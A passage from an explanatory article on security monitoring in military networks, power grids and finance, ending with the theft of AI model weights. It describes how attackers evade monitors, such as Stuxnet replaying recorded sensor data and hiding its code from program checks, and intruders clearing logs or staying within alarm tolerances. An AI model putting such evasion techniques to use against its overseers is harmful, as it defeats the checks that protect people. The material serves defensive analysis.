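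Sophos found a median dwell time of three days over nearly the same period. Sophos (2026) drew on 661 selected cases, 84% of them from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. THISDAY's summary attributes the decline partly to faster defenders and partly to faster attackers. If a ransomware gang strikes on its third day, its dwell time ends then, so a short dwell time can mean that the attacker has finished.

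Dwell time also doesn't show whether defenders discovered the intruder before the harm occurred. Farhang and Grossklags looked for when both events happened in a public database of 5,856 breaches. Of the 1,795 that involved hacking or malware, only five had an exact figure for how long the intruder took to get data out. Four of those also had a usable discovery time, and in all four the intruder got the data out before being discovered. Four cases are too few to generalise from, and Farhang and Grossklags considered the available timing data insufficient.

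### Weekly checks and log reviews

A weekly integrity check can count as real time if the asset sits unused for long enough. Suppose a developer stores a finished model for two months before release, checks its hash every Monday and keeps clean copies throughout. The developer will find a change within a week, usually with plenty of time to restore the file. But if an intruder alters the model two days before release, there is only a two in seven chance that a weekly check will catch the change before release. Checking the hash each time a server loads the file is better than any fixed schedule, because the check always comes before the first use. For a training run that keeps only three hours of checkpoints, a weekly check is far too slow.

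Integrity checks cannot detect theft, however often they run, so detection depends on reviewing logs. Whether a review catches a theft in time depends on how fast the thief works. A review every morning could catch an intruder who takes 73 hours to reach the data, or someone who copies a model slowly over a month, provided the reviewer recognises what the logs show. After a 72-minute theft, it could only help establish what was lost and how the thief got in.

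Logs may be gone before anyone reads them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the executive edition, describes intruders who clear logs and disguise changes to files. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies have planted in network equipment, lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Mandiant advises keeping logs for longer and sending them immediately to central storage, where an intruder on the original machine can't erase them. It also advises setting an alert for when a machine unexpectedly stops sending logs. That alert could reach staff within minutes, even if nobody reads the logs until the next day.

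## Monitoring in classified military networks

On a classified military network, every document has a classification and every user has a clearance, so a computer can determine whether a user may open a particular file. Monitoring can therefore enforce definite rules, although the rules against leaks conflict with those against tampering.

### Rules against leaks and contamination

In the early 1970s David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned the US military's rules on classified documents into a mathematical model. Write *L*(*s*) for the clearance of a user or program *s*, and *L*(*o*) for the classification of a file *o*, on a scale that rises from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. The Bell–LaPadula model has two main rules:

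- *s* may read *o* only if *L*(*s*) ≥ *L*(*o*), or "no read up".
- *s* may write to *o* only if *L*(*s*) ≤ *L*(*o*), or "no write down".

Suppose an analyst has a Secret clearance. The first rule lets her open a Secret battle plan but not a Top Secret one. The second stops her from saving a summary of the Secret plan in an unclassified folder. The second rule is needed even though the military trusts her, because it also covers every program she runs. If her word processor contains malicious code, the code can read the plan but can't copy it to a place where an outsider could read it. To write an unclassified memo, she has to log in at the unclassified level, where she can't open the plan.

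Labels can also include categories, such as a region or a project. A user then needs both a high enough clearance and authorization for every category on the file. Without categories, anyone with a Secret clearance can read everything marked Secret.

Kenneth Biba's model of 1977 protects integrity by turning both rules round. Here *I*(*s*) and *I*(*o*) measure how trustworthy a program and a file are:

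- *s* may read *o* only if *I*(*s*) ≤ *I*(*o*), or "no read down".
- *s* may write to *o* only if *I*(*s*) ≥ *I*(*o*), or "no write up".

For example, a program that calculates artillery targets should have a high integrity rating. The first rule stops it from using a map downloaded from a public website, because a false map would produce false targets. The second rule stops a web browser with a low rating from changing the target list.

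Bell–LaPadula protects only confidentiality, and Biba protects only integrity. Bell–LaPadula alone lets an unclassified user overwrite a Top Secret file that he can't read. But if a network applies both models with a single scale, a subject *s* can read an object *o* only if *L*(*s*) ≥ *L*(*o*) under Bell–LaPadula and *L*(*s*) ≤ *L*(*o*) under Biba. The two levels must therefore be equal. The same is true for writing, so no information can move between levels.

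Separate scales for secrecy and integrity avoid that deadlock, but some necessary transfers still violate one model or the other. A software company's security update can enter a Secret network under Bell–LaPadula because it is public, but Biba forbids the transfer because the update comes from a less trusted network. Releasing a press statement based on a Secret report is allowed under Biba but violates Bell–LaPadula. Every real network therefore needs exceptions, in which a trusted person or program checks a file and changes its label, and much of a classified network's equipment and procedure exists to control them.

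### Separate networks, diodes and guards

The simplest way to enforce the rules is to give each classification its own network, with its own computers and cables. The Pentagon's Secret network, SIPRNet, works like a classified internet. Takai and Ferguson (2011) reported in their *Joint Statement for the Record* to a Senate committee that it linked about 2,000 military sites and had between 400,000 and 500,000 users. Guards and locks protect its connections, and encryption isolates its traffic from other networks. A flaw in a machine's operating system can't leak a file from SIPRNet to the internet if the machine has no route there. Separation also makes some monitoring easy, because any direct link between two levels is a fault, no matter who set it up.

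Data still has to move between networks, and a data diode is a link that can carry it in only one direction. It is typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so no software error can make it send anything back. Ordinary network connections depend on the receiver confirming what has arrived, so computers on each side of the diode have to imitate a normal connection. The receiver can detect missing packets from gaps in their numbering but can't request them again, so the sender usually adds redundant data that lets the receiver repair small losses.

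A diode protects either confidentiality or integrity, depending on its direction. A diode pointing into a Secret network lets in weather data and software updates while blocking any leak through the link. Malicious code can enter the same way, although it can't send data back through the diode. A diode pointing out protects the integrity of the network behind it, since nothing can enter through the link, but it would be a poor choice for a network that holds secrets because it lets data out.

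Where files must go both ways, or only some files may leave, the military uses a cross-domain guard, a computer that sits between two networks and examines each transfer. A typical guard works in this order:

1. It confirms who sent the file, and that the sender may transfer this type of file to this destination.
2. It checks that the file really has the format its name suggests, then extracts the content it recognises.
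3. It compares the content with a policy, for example by looking for classification markings or for coordinates outside a permitted area.
4. It builds a new file from the approved content and discards the original.
5. It sends the new file on and records the transfer. If a check fails, it blocks the file or passes it to a human reviewer.

Rebuilding the file strips out malicious code on the way in and hidden text, such as old drafts and comments, on the way out. Guards work best on rigid formats such as a position report, where each field has a small range of legal values. They do badly with free text, because a reworded secret may contain none of the terms on the guard's list. Human reviewers understand more, but they are slower and get tired.

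### Watching users and machines

A guard examines files at a network's boundary. American agencies use user activity monitoring to see what people do inside the network. President Obama's Executive Order 13587, signed in October 2011 after the WikiLeaks disclosures, required agencies to set up insider threat programs and created the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) to guide them. The Committee on National Security Systems issued the technical requirements in February 2014 in its Directive 504.

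The task force's bulletin *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (NITTF, 2017) lists five minimum capabilities. An agency must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, collect the full content of applications such as email and chat, follow a document even after someone renames or moves it, and tie all of this to a specific user. The recordings should go to a system that can identify anomalous behaviour. According to NITTF, the committee added an annex on privileged users, such as system administrators, in 2016.

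This monitoring is far more intrusive than most office monitoring, but how quickly it exposes a spy depends on what the agency does with the data it collects. The directive defines monitoring as serving both to detect insider threats and to support investigations. A recording that nobody examines for six months can still help an investigator convict a spy. To stop the spy in time, the agency also needs analysts who can tell a suspicious search from one explained by a new assignment, and who can get the account suspended. Because there are so many users and so few spies, most of the analysts' alerts will be false, for the reasons Axelsson gave.

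The Pentagon's Comply-to-Connect program identifies each device before it joins a network and checks its configuration, security updates and protective software. A device that fails can be moved to a restricted network until an administrator repairs it. The checks protect both confidentiality and integrity, because a badly configured laptop could leak files or bring in malicious code.

Measured boot looks deeper, at the software that loads before the operating system. Each piece of start-up software hashes the next before running it, and a security chip combines that hash with the value already in one of its registers:

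new value = *H*(old value followed by the hash of the next component)

where *H* is the hash function. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, and only a restart clears it. If an intruder replaces the second of five components, the first component has already recorded the replacement's hash by the time it runs, and nothing it does later can restore the final value that remote attestation should report. But the check covers start-up, so it may miss an attack on a machine that has been running for months.

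Under a two-person rule, one person requests a sensitive action, such as copying files to a disc, and a colleague must approve it before it happens. If each independently had a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that both were would be one in 10,000. But a busy colleague may approve every request without checking it, in which case the rule adds very little protection.

These are typical arrangements, though agencies differ:

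| Method | Main aim | What it observes | How fast | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Confidentiality and integrity | Unauthorised links, if staff scan for them | Separation is constant, scans are periodic | Network staff remove the link |
| Data diode | Confidentiality pointing in, integrity pointing out | Gaps in the incoming data | Blocks return traffic at once | Operators arrange for the data to be sent again |
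| Cross-domain guard | Confidentiality going out, integrity coming in | The content and labels of each file | Seconds, or hours with human review | The guard blocks the file, and a reviewer settles doubtful cases |
| User activity monitoring | Mainly confidentiality | Keystrokes, screens, messages and files | Collects continuously, but review may take months | Insider-threat analysts, then supervisors or investigators |
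| Device check | Confidentiality and integrity | Identity, configuration and updates | Before connection, then at intervals | Software isolates the device and an administrator repairs it |
| Measured boot with attestation | Integrity | Hashes of start-up software | At each start or each request for access | A server refuses access or withholds keys |
| Two-person rule | Confidentiality and integrity | The requested action | Before the action | The second person refuses and reports it |

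### Manning: little monitoring where it mattered

In early 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks and gave them to WikiLeaks. Her clearance covered what she read, so the "no read up" rule would not have stopped her. She broke the "no write down" rule when she moved Secret files onto removable media and out of the network.

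According to Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011), the military had deliberately allowed such copying so that officials could download files and move them quickly between networks, including those of coalition partners. Takai and Ferguson linked this to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had exposed failures to share intelligence within the government. As a result, a large amount of data had little or no access control.

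Two Pentagon reviews then found that units in the field relied too heavily on removable media and that the department had only a "limited capability" to detect anomalous behaviour on classified networks. Servers kept logs, which prosecutors used at Manning's trial, but nobody used them to detect the leak as it happened. The authorities learned of it in May 2010 from Adrian Lamo, a former hacker she had confided in online.

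The technology for closer monitoring already existed. In Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened*, Senator Susan Collins points out that Congress had required audit capabilities and access controls on classified systems in 2007. The Pentagon started installing monitoring software on computers in the United States in 2008. Installation was harder in Iraq, where Ferguson said the systems were "cobbled together" from varied equipment, so the computers there were among the least protected.

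An Army investigation found that Manning's immediate supervisors didn't follow the procedures for overseeing the secure area, an official told CBS News. O'Brien's *US v Pfc. Manning, Secretary of the Army 15-6* records an officer's testimony that the general in charge of the investigation sent him a letter for failing to make sure the area was properly certified.

The Pentagon first stopped most SIPRNet machines from writing to removable media. By March 2011 about 12% still could, for operational reasons. If SIPRNet had even one machine for every four users, that was at least 12,000 machines, though Takai and Ferguson called them "few". The monitoring software was to report each write and any unauthorised attempt in real time. Some of the machines were kiosks that needed two people to operate.

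If someone is reading them, the reports of each write cut the time to detect a copy from months to seconds. Access control was harder to improve. The Pentagon planned to give 500,000 users smart cards by the end of 2012, so that a server could check a person's identity and role before releasing a file. But Takai and Ferguson warned that general intelligence analysts would still need enormous amounts of data to do their jobs. Manning was an intelligence analyst, so a role-based system might have let her read much of the same material.

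### Snowden: copying that looked like work

In a post by the Federation of American Scientists (2012), the officials Takai and Ferguson say that US Cyber Command was monitoring SIPRNet and could now report certain anomalous behaviour, and that knowing this would deter people. Five months later Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, began copying large numbers of files. He was on NSA's own networks rather than SIPRNet, but the agency had far more technical skill than an Army unit in Iraq. Takai and Ferguson had also praised an NSA program for picking suspicious events out of audit records.

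The main official account of Snowden's case, the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), puts the number of documents he removed at more than 1.5 million. His copying didn't trigger NSA's alerts for abnormal traffic because large transfers were part of his job, as reading forty checkpoints a week was for the researcher in the earlier example. In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's network drive held far more data than most people's and asked him about it, but accepted his explanation because it fitted his duties.

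That conversation may have been NSA's best chance to stop him. He started copying in July 2012 and left for Hong Kong in May 2013, so the agency had about ten months. But the colleague knew only about the unusual storage and had an innocent explanation for it. The colleague would have had more reason to report it if the agency had required someone else to check such explanations against a work order.

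The committee thought relatively simple measures, including automatic detection of bulk downloading and two-person control of transfers to removable media, would have prevented the loss or greatly reduced it. It directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to its most privileged administrators and some in the next tier.

Parts of the committee's account are disputed. Its staff didn't interview Snowden or his colleagues, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that his supporters call the review biased and that Snowden rejects its conclusions. Much of the dispute concerns his motives and character. The findings about missed alerts are probably more reliable, because they come largely from NSA's own documents and staff and are embarrassing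 to the agency.

### Teixeira: colleagues who saw the signs

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer systems for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He posted classified information to online chat groups during 2022 and early 2023, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023. By then the government had spent more than a decade building programs to counter insider threats.

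According to the FBI's affidavit, one agency could tell when the suspect had opened a particular document, and another had a record of him searching its classified network for the word "leak" on 6 April, as news of the disclosures spread. These records helped the FBI confirm its suspicion within days, but they came too late to prevent the leaks.

People in his unit had seen him taking notes on classified intelligence as early as September 2022. The following month, a superior told him to stop his "deep dives" into material he didn't need. In early 2023 someone again found him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. His supervisors had seen enough to justify calling in security officials, even though they didn't know he was posting secrets online.

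The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* summarises an inspector general's inquiry into how well the unit followed security rules. According to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*, the inquiry held Teixeira solely responsible for the leaks but found that members of his unit had enabled them by not properly supervising his access. They also did not respond properly to at least four security incidents. The inspector general found that some members had deliberately withheld what they knew from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction, and that full reports could have shortened the leaks by several months. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people.

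Teixeira's colleagues had detected a problem, but nobody passed the case to someone with the authority to suspend his access, so the response time in the earlier inequality had no limit. More sensors alone would probably not have fixed this. A unit is also likely to delay reporting a colleague if the report could end his career, so a lesser first step might help, such as temporarily suspending his access while security staff investigate.

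The Manning, Snowden and Teixeira cases can't show how often military monitoring works. They became famous because the government didn't prevent the leaks, and it has good reason to keep quiet about leaks it does prevent. All three leakers were also insiders who, unlike most spies, wanted other people to read the documents.

### Current Pentagon policy

The Pentagon is moving its networks to "zero trust", under which users and devices don't get access to anything just because they are inside a network. Systems check each request against the person's identity and role, the state of the device and the sensitivity of the data. The department's 2022 strategy set a deadline of 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027, for completing the 91 activities that make up its "target level". A further 61 activities make up an "advanced level".

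Zero trust should help most against an intruder who has stolen a password, because the password alone no longer opens every system. It would also restrict an insider to fewer files. But an administrator who is allowed to move large amounts of data will pass the checks, so the system still needs a way to judge whether a permitted action makes sense.

On 24 September 2025 the Pentagon announced a new way of managing risk to its systems, as Friedman (2025) reported in *Pentagon launches new cyber risk management approach focused on speed, continuous monitoring*. Under the older approach, officials examined a system's security and then authorised it for a long period, during which it could change substantially. GovCIO's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense* describes the new approach as a move from "snapshot in time" compliance to continuous defence.

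The Department of Defense's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, divides a system's life into five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. During testing, the system starts sending data to a monitoring service. At onboarding, security staff accept the system either fully or in part, with partial acceptance involving isolation, new sensors and a further risk review. During operations, automated dashboards and alerts track the system's risks in real time. When a risk is high, a watch officer decides whether to disconnect the system.

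Giving that decision to a watch officer is probably the most useful part of the design, because someone on duty can then act on an alert. The officer still faces the same trade-off as a developer deciding whether to halt a training run, since disconnecting a system could cut off a commander during an operation. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* list continuous monitoring among ten principles and also call for operational continuity.

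The tenets describe monitoring for threats, vulnerabilities and gaps in compliance. This might catch an unpatched server within minutes, but it wouldn't necessarily catch an employee reading files on a patched and compliant server. Detecting that still requires user activity monitoring. The chart and the tenets are plans, so they don't show how many systems meet them.

Past reforms took longer than their announcements suggested. Homeland Security Today reported that, while Manning was still in prison, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had a mixed record on the changes ordered after her leak. NSA listed its own improvements to make after Snowden. A year after his first disclosures, many were unfinished, including some of the simpler ones. The House Intelligence Committee's summary noted that four were still outstanding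 in August 2016, after three years.

That same month the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the NSA had not fully introduced technology to oversee privileged users. The agency had also not effectively reduced the number of those users or of people authorised to transfer data. Some server racks were not consistently secure, and some high-risk users could still log in without a second form of authentication. These findings are ten years old and concern one agency, so they are weak evidence about military networks in 2026.

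A more recent inquiry, into Teixeira's unit, found that the unit had no controls for monitoring print jobs and that night-shift workers could print large numbers of classified documents without supervision. These gaps existed at least eight years after Directive 504 required agencies to monitor what their users did on any device with government information.

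## Monitoring in power grids, industrial plants and finance

Industrial networks are easier to monitor than military ones, where people's work changes from week to week, because most industrial traffic comes from machines that repeat the same few messages all day. A controller that reports the pressure in a pipe every second will probably still do so next year, so an unusual message stands out. Banks have a similar advantage because money should never appear in a ledger or disappear from it without an explanation.

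### Watching without disturbing the plant

Industrial monitoring is usually passive. An engineer sets a network switch to send a copy of its traffic to a sensor, or fits a splitter that diverts some of the light from an optical fibre. The sensor reads the copy and sends nothing to the plant's machines. This suits a sector that puts availability first, because some old controllers crash when a security scanner sends them an unexpected message.

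A passive sensor records only the traffic on the links it is attached to, so large utilities need many of them. Dominion Energy's transmission business installed more than 450 in three states to cover about 16,000 devices, according to Dragos (2025), the security company that supplied them. A passive sensor also misses the traffic when a technician plugs a laptop directly into a controller, and an overloaded switch may drop some of the traffic it copies to the sensor.

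The monitoring software compares traffic with a baseline of which devices normally communicate and which commands they send. For example, a server that records data might be allowed to read a circuit breaker's position but not to open the breaker. To tell those commands apart, the sensor has to read each message's contents as well as its addresses. *Reliability Standard CIP-015-1 and the Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM) Journey*, from MRO, one of the regional bodies that oversee the North American grid, suggests looking for control messages from devices that have no reason to send them. It gives the example of the malware used in the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid, which tried to send illegitimate commands to field equipment.

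If an intruder is already active while the software learns the baseline, the intruder's traffic becomes part of it. Comparing traffic with the baseline also can't reveal an attacker who uses permitted commands from a permitted machine. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, intruders took over operators' workstations and opened breakers with the operators' own control software.

An attacker can also change the program a controller uses to decide when to open a valve or stop a motor. Engineers keep an approved copy of each program and compare it with the one the controller is running. The comparison covers the instructions and fixed settings but leaves out temperatures, timers and other values that change as the plant runs. This check is active, because a computer has to request the program from the controller, so engineers tend to run it on a schedule. Between checks, a passive sensor can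 raise an alarm if someone loads a new program over the network.

### Checking readings against physics

A false sensor reading can come from the right device in the right format. Process-based anomaly detection looks for false readings by checking whether the sensors' readings are physically consistent with one another.

Suppose a water tank is 5 metres tall and has a base area *A* of 20 square metres. If *h*(0) is the level at the start, the level after *t* hours should be

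*h*(*t*) = *h*(0) + (inflow − outflow) × *t* / *A*

At noon the sensor reports a level of 3 metres. For the next two hours, the meters show 12 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 6 flowing out. The level should rise by 30 centimetres an hour and reach 3.6 metres by two o'clock. If the sensor still reports 3 metres at that point, 12 cubic metres of water are unaccounted for.

Instruments are never exact, so the monitor needs a tolerance. If each flow meter is accurate to 1%, the two together could be wrong by 0.18 cubic metres an hour, which changes the expected level by 0.9 centimetres an hour. If the level sensor is accurate to 1 centimetre, comparing two of its readings adds up to 2 centimetres. Measurement error could therefore explain a discrepancy of at most 2 centimetres plus 0.9 for each hour, or 3.8 centimetres after two hours, far less than the 60 in the example. An alarm set at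 this rising limit would sound after about four minutes, while the tank would take six hours and 40 minutes to overflow.

The alarm doesn't show which reading is wrong, or whether any of them is. The level sensor may be stuck, someone may have falsified its reading, or a flow meter may be faulty. The tank could also be leaking 6 cubic metres an hour, in which case all three instruments are right. An attacker who knows the tolerance can also stay within it. If the meters were perfectly accurate, a thief could siphon off more than 4 cubic metres a day without setting off this alarm.

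### Stuxnet and the need for an independent source

A physics check fails if the attacker controls all the readings it uses. An attacker who consistently falsifies the level and both flow readings can keep the equation balanced while the tank overflows.

The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, used this kind of deception against uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither country has confirmed its involvement. It could spread on USB sticks and so reach computers with no internet connection. Some of its files had valid digital signatures, made with keys belonging to two Taiwanese hardware companies.

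Stuxnet could defeat a check that compared a controller's running program with the approved copy. The plant's engineers used Siemens software on Windows computers to read and write controller programs, and the worm replaced the component that communicated with the controllers. When an engineer requested a program, the replacement left out the malicious instructions, so a comparison made on an infected computer would have found no difference.

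The worm also falsified sensor readings. Ralph Langner, a German control-system specialist, found that the part of the code aimed at the centrifuges' valves recorded 21 seconds of normal data and replayed it in a loop during an attack. The recorded values came from a real process, so they would probably have passed a test of their consistency with one another. A test for exact repetition might have caught them, since random noise keeps real measurements from repeating exactly. Another part of the code changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

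To detect an attack like this, a monitor needs at least one source of data that the attacker doesn't control. A vibration sensor wired to a separate recorder could have shown the motors changing speed, whatever the controllers reported. An engineer could also have read the controllers' programs with a clean computer and compared them with copies kept offline. That would have worked against Stuxnet because the software that hid its code ran on the engineers' computers. Malware that changed a controller's own operating software might make the controller return a false copy of its program even to a clean computer. The separate recorder would be useless if it sent its data through an infected server.

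### The intrusion at Littleton

Many intruders don't need anything as elaborate as Stuxnet because nobody is looking for them. By February 2023, the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon was inside the network of Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small utility in Massachusetts. The utility didn't find out until November, when the FBI called. Its general manager, Nick Lawler, told the American Public Power Association that he suspected the call was a scam until federal agents arrived the following Monday.

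The call came on the Friday before Thanksgiving week, so the intruders had been in the utility's systems for roughly 260 to 290 days, more than twice the median of 122 days that Mandiant reported for espionage in 2025. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* and SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* both round the figure up slightly.

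Littleton had begun installing Dragos's sensors a month or two before the call. The sensors helped the utility confirm where the intruders were going, though they didn't provide the first warning. According to Dragos (2025), they detected the intruders moving between machines through file-sharing and remote-desktop connections close to the control equipment. Administrators use the same kinds of connection, and any baseline from those first weeks would probably have included the intruders' traffic.

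The intrusion was easier because a contractor hadn't finished updating a firewall and an administrator's password gave access to the whole network. After the discovery, federal officials wanted to keep watching the group to learn its methods, which left the network exposed for about another month. The utility then rebuilt the network and isolated its most important parts from one another.

The intrusion did not interrupt the electricity supply. The Record reports that the intruders sought information on operating procedures and the layout of the grid, and that the compromised data included no sensitive customer information. American officials believe Volt Typhoon is preparing for sabotage in case of a conflict with the United States; China denies this. If the officials are right, the theft of confidential plans could be the first stage of an attack on availability.

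### The new rules for the American grid

Littleton isn't part of the bulk electric system, the high-voltage network covered by federal reliability standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes those standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Until recently, the security rules in those standards focused on the "electronic security perimeter", the boundary around a utility's control network.

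FERC explained why perimeter rules were insufficient in its order approving a new standard, *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025). These rules treat staff and vendors with authorised access as trustworthy, although either could bring in a threat. Once inside, an attacker could gain administrator rights, move between machines and run malicious code without anyone noticing. FERC also cited a NIST estimate, not specific to utilities, that more than 75% of network traffic now travels between servers, where perimeter defences don't monitor it.

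CIP-015-1 has three requirements:

- R1: The utility must monitor traffic inside the perimeter, detect anomalous activity and evaluate it.
- R2: It must keep the data associated with any anomaly.
- R3: It must protect the monitoring data against unauthorised deletion or change.

NERC's *CIP-015-1* lets utilities choose which traffic to collect if they document a risk-based reason. A documented baseline is one accepted form of compliance evidence. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* records that the drafters expected systems to compare traffic with the baseline continuously, but the standard sets no deadline for evaluating an anomaly. Under the standard's retention requirement, R2, a utility that mistakes an intruder's traffic for normal activity may not have kept it by the time investigators need it.

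When FERC approved the standard, it told NERC to extend the requirements to systems outside the perimeter that control access, such as the servers that check passwords and door badges. An attacker who takes over one of these can enter the control network as a trusted user. Industry associations objected to the cost, warned that additional tools would produce more false alarms, and wanted the remaining risk studied first. The warning about false alarms is reasonable, given Axelsson's arithmetic, but leaving these systems unwatched would give an intruder an obvious way around the monitoring.

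NERC's board adopted the extended standard, CIP-015-2, on 17 June 2026, according to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-015-2* (2026), from the operator of Ontario's grid. FERC approved it on 10 August. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) gives the schedule, which comes down to this:

| Date | Systems that utilities must monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | Control networks at main and backup control centres, under CIP-015-1 |
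| 1 October 2029 | Access-control systems for those centres, as CIP-015-2 replaces CIP-015-1 |
| 1 October 2030 | Control networks at other covered sites, such as power plants and substations |
| 1 October 2031 | Access-control systems for those other sites |

ReliabilityFirst, another regional body, lists the same 2028 and 2029 dates for the two standards in its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). FERC first ordered internal monitoring in January 2023, almost nine years before the last deadline. NERC's *Implementation Plan* for the first standard attributes the long lead time partly to the small number of vendors and partly to the difficulty of scheduling the outages that installation may require.

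Dragos found adequate network monitoring in 46% of the industrial environments it assessed. Dragos sells monitoring, and its clients aren't a random sample, so the share across all industrial environments could be quite different.

### Controlling changes to a ledger

Businesses had to guard against dishonest insiders long before they had computers. In 1987 the computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned these business methods into a security model. They argued that military secrecy rules didn't suit companies, which worry more about fraud and error.

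Under the Clark–Wilson model, users can change protected records only by running approved procedures, each of which has to leave the records in a valid state. A "transfer" procedure, for example, must take the same amount from one account as it adds to another. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and record, so a clerk might be able to enter a payment to a supplier but not change the supplier's bank details. Each procedure also adds an entry to a log that users can't rewrite.

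The Clark–Wilson model handles untrusted input better than the Biba model, which forbids a trusted program from reading such input. Under Clark–Wilson, an approved procedure may read a payment request from a public website but must validate or reject it.

Separation of duties means that no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone. The clerk who enters a payment can't also approve it, and the person who certifies a procedure can't run it. This control has the same weaknesses as the military's two-person rule.

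The model also calls for regular checks that the records are still valid. For a bank account, the basic check is

yesterday's balance + deposits − withdrawals = today's balance

An account balance follows the tank equation with money instead of water, except that a ledger has no measurement error. If an account starts at $500,000, receives $120,000 and pays out $90,000, it should hold exactly $530,000. Even a one-cent difference means that something is wrong, so a thief can't pass off missing money as measurement error.

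A bank's books still balance if they correctly record a fraudulent payment, so banks also reconcile their records with those kept by other parties. In February 2016, thieves used Bangladesh Bank's connection to the SWIFT payment network to order almost $1 billion in transfers from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Their malware deleted evidence from the local database and interfered with the printer that produced paper confirmations. It could not reach the records in New York, which could show what had happened. But the thieves struck just before the weekend in Bangladesh, and $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines before the bank could stop it.

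### Weekly checks for payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that handle card data. Version 4.0.1 requires a tool that compares critical files, such as programs and system settings that rarely change, at least once a week and alerts staff to unauthorised changes. A newer rule, mandatory since 31 March 2025, requires a similar check of online payment pages as the customer's browser receives them. This check is weekly by default, but a business can choose another interval if a risk analysis justifies it.

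Clark–Wilson controls changes before they happen and works for balances that change every second, while the card standard's file check detects changes afterwards and works only for files that should stay the same. The two fit together well because Clark–Wilson relies on procedures staying unchanged after approval, which a file check can confirm.

Attackers who alter a file to steal data can take a lot in the week between checks. In 2018 attackers added a script to British Airways' website that copied customers' card details for 15 days. The airline first estimated that this affected about 380,000 payments, or roughly 25,000 a day. A weekly check would have found the script much sooner, after three and a half days on average, but the attackers would already have had the card details from nearly 90,000 payments.

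### Where confidentiality gets less attention

Integrity checks in industry and finance work well because engineers and accountants can say precisely what correct data looks like. But these checks can't detect copying, and neither can comparing file hashes.

Monitoring under CIP-015 might catch a thief whose connections look unusual, but CIP-015 is a reliability standard and doesn't limit how much data may leave. Separate grid standards protect sensitive information about control systems. Revisions that took effect in January 2024 clarified the rules on access to this information and allow methods such as encryption, according to ReliabilityFirst. They mainly cover who can get the information, so they don't replace a monitor that can spot someone with valid access taking too much of it.

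Finance takes more care with card data. PCI DSS requires businesses to make stored card numbers unreadable and forbids merchants from keeping the three- or four-digit security code after a payment is authorised. Banks can also limit the harm from theft by cancelling the stolen card and refunding the customer.

In 2017 intruders spent about 76 days taking personal data from Equifax, an American credit bureau. The breach affected about 147 million people and exposed Social Security numbers, which are difficult to replace, and birth dates, which can't be replaced. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but the device's certificate had expired, so the traffic passed through uninspected. When staff installed a new certificate, they noticed the suspicious traffic almost immediately.

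## Keeping model weights from leaving

A developer cannot recall stolen weights, so it has to stop the thief before the copy is complete. There are dozens of ways into a company's systems, but a thief working over the network also has to transfer a very large file out, which takes time.

### Ways to steal a model

The 38 methods of theft on RAND's 2024 list fall into nine categories:

| Category | Methods | Example |
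|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim hasn't patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a login product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Imitating a model through its answers |
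| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Hiding a device in the building, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a vendor that has access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Many of the methods for stealing model weights are ordinary hacking and spying. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer. The software's vendor had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. RAND considers eight of the 38 methods out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for the leading state hackers. A strong defence in one category doesn't make up for a weak one in another; for example, an engineer who takes a bribe can still leak a model from a company with excellent encryption.

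The best-known leaks didn't need advanced methods. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on the internet, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks seem to have come from people outside the developer who had received the weights legitimately, so monitoring the developer's own servers wouldn't have caught either one. In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, though it could only count leaks that had become public.

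### Copying and imitation

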